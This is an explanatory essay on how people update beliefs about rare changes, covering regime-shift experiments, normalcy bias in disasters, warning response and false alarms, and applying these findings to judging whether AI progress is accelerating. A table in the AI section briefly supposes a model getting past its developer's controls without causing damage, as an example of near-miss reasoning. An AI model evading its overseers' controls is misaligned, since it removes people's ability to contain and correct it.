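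If p was the probability of a shift at the end of last quarter, q is the chance of a shift each quarter and d is the ratio of three, the calculation after a fast reading is

p′ = p + (1 − p)q

new odds = d × p′/(1 − p′)

In the first quarter p is 0, so p′ is 5% and the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. A fast reading triples the odds to 0.158, a probability of 14%. A second fast reading raises the probability to 40%. The table also includes a less reliable measure and a more reliable one.

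| Fast readings in a row | 60% reliable | 75% reliable | 90% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 2 | 17% | 40% | 83% |
| 3 | 29% | 69% | 98% |
| 4 | 42% | 88% | over 99% |
| 5 | 55% | 96% | over 99% |

After one fast reading from the 75% measure, a shift is still unlikely because shifts are rare. If the fifth reading were slow, the probability of a shift would fall from 88% to 72%.

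The answer also depends heavily on q, which nobody knows for AI. Someone who puts q at 1% should reach a 3% probability that progress sped up, whatever the cause, after one fast reading from the 75% measure, and 55% after four. Someone who puts q at 20% should reach 43% and 98%. Two people can therefore disagree a lot about the same data even if both reason correctly.

### System neglect

Massey and Wu turned this problem into a game. A computer drew balls from an urn that contained mostly red balls, but before any draw it could switch permanently to an urn that contained mostly blue ones. Each urn's main color made up 60%, 75% or 90% of its balls, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago played 18 rounds of ten draws. They saw both percentages throughout, and after each draw they stated the probability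 that the computer had switched. More accurate answers earned more money.

The correct probability after a single blue ball on the first draw varies enormously.

| Chance of a switch before each draw | 60% urns | 90% urns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3% | 16% |
| 20% | 27% | 69% |

Someone who looked only at the ball would give the same answer in all four cases. An answer of 25% would be far too high in the first and far too low in the last. Massey and Wu's system neglect hypothesis is a milder version of this, in which people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. If so, they would tend to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreact when signals are precise and change is common.

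This prediction is about differences between conditions, so it could hold even if people underreacted in all of them. In the first experiment, they underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. With the most precise signals and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should typically have raised the probability by 23 percentage points, but people raised it by 12. With the noisiest signals and the rarest switches, they should have raised it by 6 points but raised it by 2. The shortfall was larger in the first case, as predicted, but larger in the second as a share of the correct revision.

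The model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers gives clearer support. A blue ball from the 60% urns should multiply the odds of a switch by 1.5, but people treated it as multiplying them by about 2.1. For the 90% urns, the correct figure is 9, but people's answers implied about 5.5. People also gave the 2% chance of a switch about 1.7 times its proper weight and the 20% chance half its proper weight.

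Careless answers could produce some of this pattern, because people can only err downward when the correct answer is close to 100%. The second experiment controlled for this by comparing cases with the same correct answer. For example, the probability that a switch has happened is 41% after three red balls followed by three blue ones, with 60% urns and a 5% chance of a switch. It is also 41% after red, red, blue, red, blue, red, with 80% urns and a 15% chance. If carelessness were the only cause, people should have been about equally accurate in both cases. Instead, they thought a switch was more likely when the sequence of balls suggested one than when the system made one likely. Of the 32 students, 29 mostly followed the predicted pattern.

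In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball. The best strategy is to predict blue once a switch is more likely than not. In the noisiest and most stable condition, students first predicted blue when the correct probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the most precise and changeable condition, they waited until it was 90%. (Some of that delay is unavoidable, since one blue ball there can take the probability from 20% to 69% without stopping near 50%.)

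Massey and Wu think people neglect the system because the signal is in the foreground and the system in the background. They build on work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but you don't know which side. Four heads in five flips looks more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the second result is better evidence of a bias toward heads. How well the flips support that bias depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is three in the first case and four in the second.

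Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, replicated the pattern with the same task and found both overreaction and underreaction. Practice helps only a little. Massey and Wu's participants improved early in the session and then stopped. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, found that participants improved significantly with experience in some of 12 environments and hardly at all in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was.

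### Forecasting demand

People show the same tendency when they forecast a number. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, had students forecast demand that was subject to temporary shocks, which affected one period, and permanent shocks, which changed its level for good. A good forecaster corrects each forecast by a share w of the latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + w × (actual demand − old forecast)

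If c is the size of the permanent shocks and n is the size of the temporary ones, the best share is

w = 2/(1 + √(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

When there are no permanent shocks, w is 0 and a forecaster should ignore the latest error. When permanent shocks are four times as large as temporary ones, w is 0.94. *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) repeated these two conditions with 274 students at two universities.

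| | Best share | Original study | Texas | Michigan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No permanent shocks | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Large permanent shocks | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first row resembles the Afrouzi experiment, in which people expected almost half of a meaningless value to persist. Kremer and colleagues found that these errors hurt performance more in stable environments than in unstable ones.

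### Weak and strong signals

People also misjudge signals when what they are judging cannot change. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, and people stated the probability that the card came from each deck. Most earlier experiments of this kind found underreaction, but those with a single draw used signals that were at least 60% reliable, while this one included signals that were just over 50% reliable.

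They measured the strength S of a signal as the logarithm of the ratio by which it should multiply the odds. On average, people responded as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

The table applies this formula to cards of different reliability.

| Reliability of the card | Correct probability | Typical answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 90% | 83% |
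| 95% | 95% | 88% |

People treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overestimating to underestimating strength at a reliability of about 64%. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is, so they move their estimate of its strength toward a middling value. As this predicts, the effect was larger in people who were less consistent or had less practice with the task.

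Basketball fans made the same errors in a task that didn't involve card counts. When 500 fans judged a team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot, they gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the proper weight.

The researchers used a different test for betting and stock options, where nobody knows the correct probability. A person who gives an event probability p has uncertainty p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. If people use information correctly, the squared changes in their probability estimates should add up, on average, to the drop in their uncertainty. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index implied probabilities that moved too much when expiration was far off and too little in roughly the last ten days. Bets on many sports followed a similar pattern. This evidence is less direct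 because the researchers had to assume that news is weaker when the outcome is further away.

### What this predicts for AI trends

No experiment found so far has tested these errors on AI trends, so the predictions here are inferences.

A single striking AI result is usually weak evidence that the trend has changed. The estimate for one model can be off by a large factor, and people hear mostly about the models that stand out. If each new model has a 5% chance of looking extraordinary on the old trend, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will. System neglect predicts that people will react too strongly to such a result if changes in the trend are rare. Theoretical work by Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, points the same way, since their model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and signals are noisy. (A result that would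 be nearly impossible on the old trend is a strong signal, and people might underreact to it.)

A long run of consistent measurements can be strong evidence even if each measurement is weak, so people who judge the whole run at once will probably underreact to it. Augenblick and colleagues also confirmed Griffin and Tversky's finding that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength.

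People who update after every measurement may make a different error. Suppose the trend cannot change from now on, but there is a 5% chance that it already has. Suppose also that each reading is independent and 60% reliable. The last column applies the card formula.

| Evidence | Correct probability | Predicted judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fast reading | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Seven fast readings, judged together | 47% | 27% |
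| Seven fast readings, judged one at a time | 47% | 54% |

In this example, underreaction to the whole run lowers the estimated probability by 20 percentage points, while overreaction to one reading has little effect. Massey and Wu's estimates imply a larger overreaction to one reading, to about 11%. But small overreactions add up when people update after each reading, so the prediction that people will underreact to a long run is less certain than it first appears.

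Slow updating can also be right if the measurements might share a flaw. Successive time horizons, for example, come from similar tasks and methods. If there is a 10% chance that a flaw would make every reading look fast even when the trend hasn't changed, no run of fast readings, however long, can raise the odds of a change more than tenfold. Measurements from different tests are stronger evidence because they are less likely to share a flaw. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale and finds that this approach can detect rapid accelerations in AI progress.

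How people react to new evidence may also depend on the question they are answering. In experiments reported in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), people underreacted to signals when they inferred the underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when they forecast outcomes. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes a similar split across earlier research. Someone might therefore be too slow to conclude that AI research is accelerating and still raise their forecast for next year's models too much.

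People can easily miss a gradual change if they keep updating their idea of normal progress, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends measuring acceleration against a fixed period. If the pace of progress rises by 20% a year, comparing each year with the one before will always give a factor of 1.2, even though progress after five years will be about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. A company that compared year to year would therefore never reach a threshold set at a factor of 2.

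## Disbelief in unprecedented disasters

The people in Massey and Wu's game knew that a switch could happen and how likely it was. A coastal resident who hears a tsunami warning for the first time doesn't know how likely a tsunami is and has no memory of a similar event. Disaster researchers have been studying since the 1950s how people respond to such warnings, and the idea of normalcy bias comes from their work.

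### Origins of the idea

The sociologist Thomas Drabek reported in his 1986 inventory of disaster research findings that people usually respond to a warning with disbelief at first. Quarantelli (1988), in *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings*, used the term "normalcy bias" for a closely related habit of giving the first signs of danger an everyday explanation. People take a distant explosion for a truck backfiring, or an earthquake for heavy traffic. If a warning is vague, they choose the most hopeful reading.

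Quarantelli, also a sociologist, saw this as only a first stage. If the signs persist and point to a close, personal danger, people look for confirmation and then act. He drew on hundreds of field studies, mostly of sudden disasters in the United States, and described passivity in the face of danger as very rare.

The psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon gave the term its broader meaning in 1994. Planners with normalcy bias underestimate the disruption a disaster will cause, while those with what Omer and Alon called abnormalcy bias underestimate how well victims can cope. As reserve officers in the Israeli army, both psychologists had helped coordinate the agencies that dealt with Gulf War victims. They proposed a "continuity principle", which holds that planners and therapists should try to preserve or restore people's daily roles, relationships and sense of their own history at every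 stage of a disaster.

The expectation of mass panic is the most familiar form of abnormalcy bias. Auf der Heide, in *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, warns that planners often rely on beliefs like this one that prove wrong when tested. Quarantelli found that people very rarely fled in panic outside confined places such as burning theaters, and that officials sometimes withheld warnings for fear of causing panic. Abnormalcy bias in officials can therefore produce what looks like normalcy bias in the public, when people carry on as usual because nobody has warned them.

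People do sometimes overreact. *When Disaster Strikes* (Robinson and Higgins, 2012) describes a study of 1,059 people who went to Israeli emergency rooms during the Iraqi missile attacks of the Gulf War. Missile explosions had injured 234 of them. Another 230 had injected themselves with atropine, a nerve gas antidote, without any exposure to gas, and seven had suffocated because they left the filters on their gas masks closed. These people had prepared for a chemical attack and acted too soon or made mistakes, which is different from mass panic.

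### The World Trade Center

On September 11, 2001, thousands of office workers in the World Trade Center had time to escape. Elia Zedeño, on the 73rd floor of the north tower, felt the building lurch and wanted somebody to shout that everything was fine, but a colleague shouted to get out. Zedeño still walked in circles for a while, looking for things to take. The journalist Ripley (2005) tells this story in *How to Get Out Alive* and cites figures from NIST, the US agency that investigated the collapse. Survivors waited an average of six minutes before heading downstairs, and some waited half an hour. About 1,000 shut down their computers first.

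Six minutes was a small part of the time available, since the north tower stood for 102 minutes after the impact and the south tower for 56. Survivors took about a minute to descend each floor, so most people on high floors spent far longer on the stairs than they had waited before leaving. But longer delays could be fatal. NIST identified at least 135 people who in theory had an open stairwell and enough time to use it but never got out.

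Disbelief was only one reason for the delays. Some people stayed to help coworkers, and many in the south tower followed instructions to stay inside. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who had evacuated the towers. Only 20% knew what to do when an alarm sounded, and 26% thought the roof could be a way out. Roughly 15% had a health problem that made it hard to walk down many flights of stairs. Gershon and colleagues linked evacuation times to how people perceived the risk, and also to poor signs, crowding and failed communications.

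Both sets of figures come from survivors recalling a chaotic morning, and they leave out anyone whose delay was fatal. The clearest sign of disbelief may come from the 1993 bombing of the same buildings, when firefighters making a final sweep found workers still at their desks six hours after the first evacuation order.

### The 2011 tsunami in Japan

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 left more than 18,000 people dead or missing in Japan, and normalcy bias became a common explanation for late evacuation. The Japanese Red Cross writes in *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* that the bias usually keeps people from worrying about small problems but delays evacuation in a disaster.

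The Japanese government surveyed 870 survivors from the three worst-hit prefectures that July.

| When they evacuated | Share of survivors |
| --- | --- |
| Immediately after the shaking | 57% |
| After doing something else first | 31% |
| When the tsunami was already close | 11% |

Among those who did not leave immediately, about a fifth said they had gone home and about a fifth said they had gone to find or collect relatives, the two most common reasons. About a tenth said that no tsunami had followed earlier earthquakes, and about as many said they had not thought of a tsunami. Only these last two answers sound like normalcy bias, because a parent who drives toward the coast to fetch a child may fully believe the warning.

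The official warning also gave some people a reason to stay. Three minutes after the earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast a 3-meter tsunami for the coast of Iwate, where the town of Taro had a 10-meter seawall. Residents who trusted both the forecast and the wall could reasonably conclude that they were safe. The agency raised its forecast about half an hour later, but power cuts kept many people from hearing the new figure, and the waves went over the wall.

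As with the World Trade Center, the survey could not include those who died. If they were more likely to have felt disbelief, the survey understates the role of disbelief.

### Floods that exceed past experience

In 1962, the geographer Robert Kates studied how people in flood-prone American towns thought about floods, and concluded that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses people thought they should worry about. People who had been through a flood prepared for another of the same size.

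The Ahr Valley in western Germany is a recent example. In 2016, the river reached a record 3.7 meters at the town of Altenahr, and many residents assumed it could rise no higher. In July 2021 it reached about 10 meters, and more than 130 people in the valley died. The official flood maps had also underestimated the danger, because they relied on measurements that began in the 1940s and so left out enormous floods in 1804 and 1910. Almost no one alive in 2021 had experienced a flood that large there, though it was not strictly unprecedented.

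Annegret Thieken and colleagues later surveyed 1,315 people in the two German states that the 2021 floods hit hardest. About a third had received no warning. Among those who were warned, 85% did not expect very severe flooding, and 46% did not know how to protect themselves. The 85% figure is the best evidence here for an error like normalcy bias, because these people had been warned. But many of the warnings contained no information about how bad the flood would be or what to do.

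After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima in 2014, the prefecture ran a disaster education campaign. *Can nudges save lives?* reports that the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. When heavy rain came that year, 0.74% evacuated, so education had evidently not been enough. But most of those who stayed home came to no harm, so we can't tell from this figure how many misjudged their danger.

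### Near misses

Kates's floodplain residents had suffered some damage, but the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied what people learn from a danger when luck prevents harm. In an experiment published in 2008, participants evaluated a manager who had skipped checks on an uncrewed spacecraft because time was short. In one version of the story, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost.

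Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, and well above the one who lost the spacecraft, even though the manager had made the same decisions in every version. Some of the participants worked for NASA or its contractors, so unfamiliarity with the field does not explain the result.

In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that near misses also affected what people would do about hurricanes. Both the general public and people with an interest in risk and natural disasters were less likely to buy flood insurance after reading that a house had escaped earlier storms by chance. The effect was still strong in a second study, which asked about evacuation and varied the stated probability of damage.

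The stated probability matters because surviving a danger is normally evidence that the danger is small. Suppose a person considers every probability from 0 to 100% equally plausible for a storm wrecking their house. After n storms without damage, they should put the chance that the next one wrecks it at 1/(n + 2), which is 10% after eight storms. But a person who already knows the probability learns nothing about the risk from escaping damage, so they would be wrong to relax because of it.

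In later experiments, people took more precautions instead of fewer when the story emphasized how close the disaster had come. Ripley's account of Manuel Chea fits this finding. Chea, who ran for the stairs as soon as the north tower stopped swaying, had escaped a house fire the year before and had been in a serious earthquake as a child. One person's story proves little, but it suggests that experience of danger can make people either quicker or slower to react, depending on what they concluded from it.

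### The claim that 70% or 80% of people have normalcy bias

Popular articles often say that about 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. The figure seems to come from several findings about different things.

| Where it appears | Figure | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ripley, citing NIST | at least 70% | World Trade Center survivors who spoke with others before trying to leave |
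| Robinson and Higgins, citing a 1994 book by the psychologist John Leach | 65% to 80% | People who become indecisive and act "stunned and bewildered" |
| Gizmodo | about 70% | People who show normalcy bias |

Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* lists Ripley's article and the journal that published Omer and Alon among its sources, but does not name a study for its 70% figure. Later writers have cited the Gizmodo article for 80%. Ripley reports that 10% to 15% of people in disasters act quickly and effectively, while 15% or less become hysterical. The 70% may have come partly from subtracting both groups, which leaves at least that share.

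Neither of the original findings measured normalcy bias. Asking a colleague what is happening is sensible after an explosion, and the survivors who did so got out. Being stunned is also different from disbelief, since a stunned person may know that the ship is sinking. Leach's paper *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004) concerns the first moments of an accident, while the disbelief that Drabek described is a response to a warning. The psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who divided disasters into phases in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), had already estimated that most victims were stunned and bewildered.

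Even if the figure refers only to freezing, it conflicts with Quarantelli's finding that passivity is rare. The kind of event may explain some of the difference. Leach's examples include accidents in which people have only moments to escape, while Quarantelli mostly wrote about floods, earthquakes and other disasters that affect whole communities. Ripley also describes a laboratory experiment in which about 45% of people stopped moving or speaking for 30 seconds or more when they performed unfamiliar tasks under pressure. No single percentage could cover all these situations, and no study seems to support 70% or 80% as the share of people with normalcy bias.

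### Whether the concept explains delay

If the only evidence for somebody's normalcy bias is that they left late, then "normalcy bias" is just another name for the delay and cannot explain it. To explain the delay, the concept has to predict something else, such as who will delay or what would make them hurry.

The social psychologist Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, goes further and argues that the bias is not strong while people are facing an alert, but takes shape afterward, when they try to make sense of what happened. This argument clearly has some merit. Someone who finishes an email during a fire alarm and then learns that the alarm was false has no reason to remember the delay or call it a bias. If the building burns down, the same delay is seen as a clear example of normalcy bias. Yamori also thinks the concept has encouraged disaster planners to rely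 too heavily on giving people information, and the low evacuation rate in Hiroshima is at least consistent with that criticism.

Studies have found many other causes of delay. Mikami and Ikeda (1985), in *Human Response to Disasters*, confirmed that people tend to interpret signs of danger as part of daily life. But in their surveys of four Japanese communities, evacuation also depended on whether people could perceive the threat directly, whether they had been advised to leave, their family circumstances and how well the community had prepared. Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed research on warnings of nuclear accidents and found that people's response depends on what a warning contains and how it reaches them.

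People also sometimes act too early, which a general preference for normality would not predict. According to *Human mobility under disasters*, people in several countries reduced their movements two to five days before COVID-19 lockdowns, and some evacuate 48 to 72 hours before mandatory hurricane orders. In an experiment reported in *Measuring and Modeling Behavioral Decision Dynamics in Collective Evacuation*, participants knew they had 60 seconds and that the shelter had room for everyone. The best strategy was to wait until the last moment, but many left after about 30 seconds, and in two of the scenarios they did worse as a result.

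Some delay is reasonable even when the danger turns out to be real. Let C be the cost of leaving at once, and let D be the extra harm from stopping to check if the danger is real. A person who checks pays C + D if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that the danger is real, checking is cheaper on average when

p < C/(C + D)

This assumes that checking has no drawback of its own and gives the right answer. If D is four times C, it makes sense to check first unless the danger is more than 20% likely. If D is 99 times C, because a delay could be fatal, the limit is 1%. A delay alone therefore doesn't show that someone judged badly. An office worker who has heard dozens of false alarms may be right to look into the corridor first, while a resident of a low-lying coast who has just felt a long earthquake should run.

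Defenders of normalcy bias can reply that it was never meant to explain all delay. Some people had good information and an easy way out, and still stayed. Robinson and Higgins describe a 1990 chemical fire in Ephrata, Pennsylvania, in which 82% of those involved did not evacuate. Workers thought from experience that the fire would not affect them, yet some were close enough to get burn holes in their jackets. Robinson and Higgins suggest that this happens because people in a new situation have no ready-made plan for it, so they either freeze or fall back on familiar routines. Yamori accepts that the concept has been useful for identifying overly optimistic decisions.

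The near-miss experiments are the defenders' best evidence. The researchers chose who read about a lucky escape, so differences in money, transport or family can't explain the result, and they didn't rely on hindsight to identify the error. The experiments show that an uneventful past can mislead people about the future, but not how much of the delay in any real disaster this caused. The surveys from New York, Japan and Germany suggest that missing information and practical obstacles often mattered as much or more.

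### Normalcy bias about AI

A fair test of normalcy bias about AI would need to rule out the same alternatives. The test makes most sense for developers and governments, because most other people can do little about the pace of AI research even if they believe the warnings. The table lists some possible responses to evidence that AI research is accelerating itself.

| Response | Likely interpretation |
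| --- | --- |
| "The test tasks are unlike real research, and I would change my mind if models did well on these other ones." | Ordinary skepticism |
| "The trend is real, but a shortage of chips will slow it within two years." | Ordinary skepticism, even if the forecast is wrong |
| "The trend is real and I know of no reason for it to stop, but we'll plan for next year to be like this one." | Normalcy bias |
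| "The model got past our controls and did no damage, so the controls are good enough." | Near-miss error, if luck prevented the damage |

Skeptics can point to something that would make the warning false, and they can say what evidence would change their minds. A person with normalcy bias relies on the fact that nothing like this has happened before. That fact does carry some weight, because most predictions of unprecedented change are wrong, and earlier false alarms about AI are a reason to start with a low probability. It stops being a good reason when a person keeps the same low probability whatever the measurements show. (Rejecting a forecast because it is unwelcome is a different error again.)

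The formula for checking also applies to AI, but the harm from delay may grow. If AI ability doubles every few months, a government that waits a year for better data may face a much larger problem than one that waits a month. A checking period that was reasonable when progress was slower can become too long.

Yamori's criticism is a reason to record these judgments in advance. People who ignored the warnings will look wise if AI progress slows, and careful skeptics will look like they were in denial if it speeds up. A developer that writes down its probability estimate, its reasons and the result that would make it act lets others distinguish careful skepticism from denial before the outcome is known.

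## From hearing a warning to acting on it

Disbelief is only one way a warning can fail. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies and described the public's response as a sequence in which people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, personalize it (conclude that it applies to them), decide what to do and act. They may also stop to seek confirmation.

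Problems can arise at every step. Mileti and Peek point out that people may not hear a siren over strong wind or an air conditioner. When told there is a 50% chance of disaster, some people think it is almost certain and others think it is fairly unlikely. For *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (2014), Bean, Liu and colleagues surveyed people after a severe flood in Boulder, Colorado. More than a quarter of those who received an alert on their phones did not think it was meant for them. People also disagreed widely about what "proceed to higher ground" meant.

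Small losses add up over six steps. If 80% of the people who reach each step get past it, only 26% will act. Actual losses may be smaller, because people usually go through the sequence again when they receive new information.

A confusing warning can also make too many people act. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave. Mileti and Peek report that 83% of the evacuees cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason for leaving.

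### The Protective Action Decision Model

Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, describe three inputs to this process. Environmental cues are things people see, hear or smell, such as a funnel cloud. Social cues come from other people's behavior, such as neighbors packing their cars. The third input is the warning, whose effect depends on who sends it, how it travels and who receives it. In Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast tornado warnings, but many residents listened to Spanish-language stations and missed them.

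People who receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it then form beliefs about the threat, the possible protective actions and the other parties involved, such as officials, scientists and employers. Beliefs about the action can matter as much as beliefs about the threat. Someone terrified of earthquakes may still not bolt their house to its foundation if they doubt it would help. In the studies Lindell and Perry reviewed, people were more likely to take precautions they considered effective. Cost and effort had only small, statistically insignificant effects, but most of the precautions in those studies were cheap.

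A person then has to answer five questions. The examples in the last column describe someone who lives by a river.

| Stage | Question | Possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | The river is rising fast. |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | My street is lower than the bridge. |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | I could leave or go upstairs. |
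| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | The house may not hold, so I should leave. |
| Protective action implementation | Do I need to do it now? | The road will flood within an hour. |

People who can't answer one of these questions look for more information. They work out what they need to know, where they could find it and whether they need it now, then return to the question with what they find. If the information is ambiguous, they can repeat this loop until it is too late to act. Others decide to leave but have no car, or won't go without a relative who is somewhere else.

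The last question is especially difficult when a threat has no date. Lindell and Perry give the example of a forecast of a 67% chance of a damaging earthquake within 30 years. People who receive such a forecast have little reason to act on any particular day. They tend to follow the news passively, and may keep doing so until the earthquake happens.

Lindell and Perry acknowledge that few people go through every stage in exactly this order, and that it is not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves. Because the model lets people skip stages and go back, it can describe almost any response after the fact, so it is more useful as a checklist of what a warning might lack. Lindell and Perry conclude from earlier research that poor responses to disasters result more often from inadequate information than from faulty thinking.

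### Milling and confirmation

Milling is the period after a warning in which people talk, look around and search for information before they act. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), it happens whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it. People also delay to gather their families, pack and fill the car with gas.

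Warning confirmation, a common part of milling, means seeking a second source before accepting a warning as true. People typically turn to a different source through a different channel, such as phoning a neighbor after hearing a siren. This is often sensible. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a threat is real, and each source is three times as likely to give a warning if the threat is real as if it isn't. One warning should raise the probability to 25%, and a second, independent warning should raise it to 50%. But if the second source only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 25%.

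Confirming a warning makes people more likely to follow its advice, but it takes time they may not have. A warning that answers more of their questions should therefore shorten the delay. Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) found in *Milling and Public Warnings* that longer messages made people less inclined to search for more information.

The 2014 report on phone alerts, by the same six researchers, describes such an experiment. They showed each of 155 people one of four alerts about a radiation emergency. US phone alerts at the time could contain only 90 characters. One alert used the standard order of contents, and the other three were versions the researchers had tried to improve. Participants then rated how well they understood the alert, how likely they and others were to be hurt, and how likely they would be to look for more information before acting. The table shows the share of people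 whose scores were in the upper range.

| Message | Understanding | Sense of personal risk | Intention to mill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, 90 characters | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Improved, 90 characters | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Improved, 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Improved, 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

The longest message did significantly better than the standard one on all three measures. But only about 40 people saw each message, and they reported what they thought they would do in an imaginary emergency. Bean and colleagues also say there is nothing special about the longest message's length of 1,380 characters. It probably worked because it had room for detailed instructions.

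Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They gave 468 people either a complete 1,380-character message or a version that lacked one element (the source, the instructions, the description of the hazard, the location or the time). Without instructions, the share of people with a good understanding of what to do fell from 52% to 17%, and the share with a strong intention to mill rose from 46% to 66%. Removing any of the other elements did not significantly increase milling.

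Short messages also left people more dependent on what they already knew. With 90 characters, 67% of participants had a strong intention to mill after a radiation alert, compared with 52% after a tsunami alert. With 1,380 characters, the figures were 51% and 48%. One emergency manager said they would act immediately on an alert about a flash flood or a gunman, but would try to verify one about radiation. (The emergency managers in the study nevertheless preferred 140-character messages, because they thought the public wouldn't read long ones.)

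Field studies measure real behavior but have other weaknesses. Before the first phone alert of the Boulder flood, about a third of residents were checking local media. Within 15 minutes of the alert, almost half were. People whose alerts included a link to more information began avoiding flooded areas after an average of 112 minutes, compared with 298 minutes for those whose alerts did not. The difference was statistically significant, but individual delays varied enormously. The alerts were also not randomly assigned, so the link may not have caused the faster response.

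In Boulder, people who had more information about when the flood would arrive delayed less, but the length of the delay was unrelated to how frightened they were. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment in which people responded more when less time remained before the severe weather. Warnings that described the likely damage worked no better than those that described only the weather. The researchers attribute the effect of timing to fear, which is hard to reconcile with the Boulder result. Both findings make sense if people act when they believe time is short, whether or not they are afraid.

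### False alarms

The dam-failure alarm in Carnation, Washington, has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for other residents, but eventually found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said they would still feel a rush of panic at another alarm, but would wait to find out whether it was real.

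In 1990, Mileti and Sorensen listed this "cry wolf" effect among the myths about public warnings because field studies had not supported it. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal.

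The effect is substantial, but most people evidently still respond to warnings after false alarms. The comparison can't fully establish cause, since places with many false alarms may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Residents also often don't know how reliable their warnings have been. A county's actual false alarm rate predicts how residents respond to tornado warnings, but it doesn't predict how many false alarms they think they have had.

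LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied the question in the laboratory, where they could control the false alarms. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports an experiment with the same task. In the task, students managed a simulated road-salting company. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

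A computer program advised most of the students whether to salt. For some, it recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, and for others the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%. Eighteen of the 60 nights were freezing. A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who received none.

| Chance of freezing needed for a warning | Share of warnings that were false | Freezing nights without a warning | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
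| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.6 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.7 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.8 | 1.00 |

Even the ideal program, which used the 20% threshold, was wrong almost two-thirds of the time when it recommended salt. Such a high rate of false alarms is normal when a missed disaster is much worse than an unnecessary precaution, so it does not show that a warning system is badly designed.

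Trust rose slightly as false alarms became less common, but compliance was lowest for the program with the fewest false alarms. Perhaps students learned to ignore that program because it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Among students who received only advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of their decisions.

Stating the probability of freezing helped more. When LeClerc added it to the 20% program's advice, the average expected cost of students' decisions fell from $1,050 a night to $991, and compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust also rose, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

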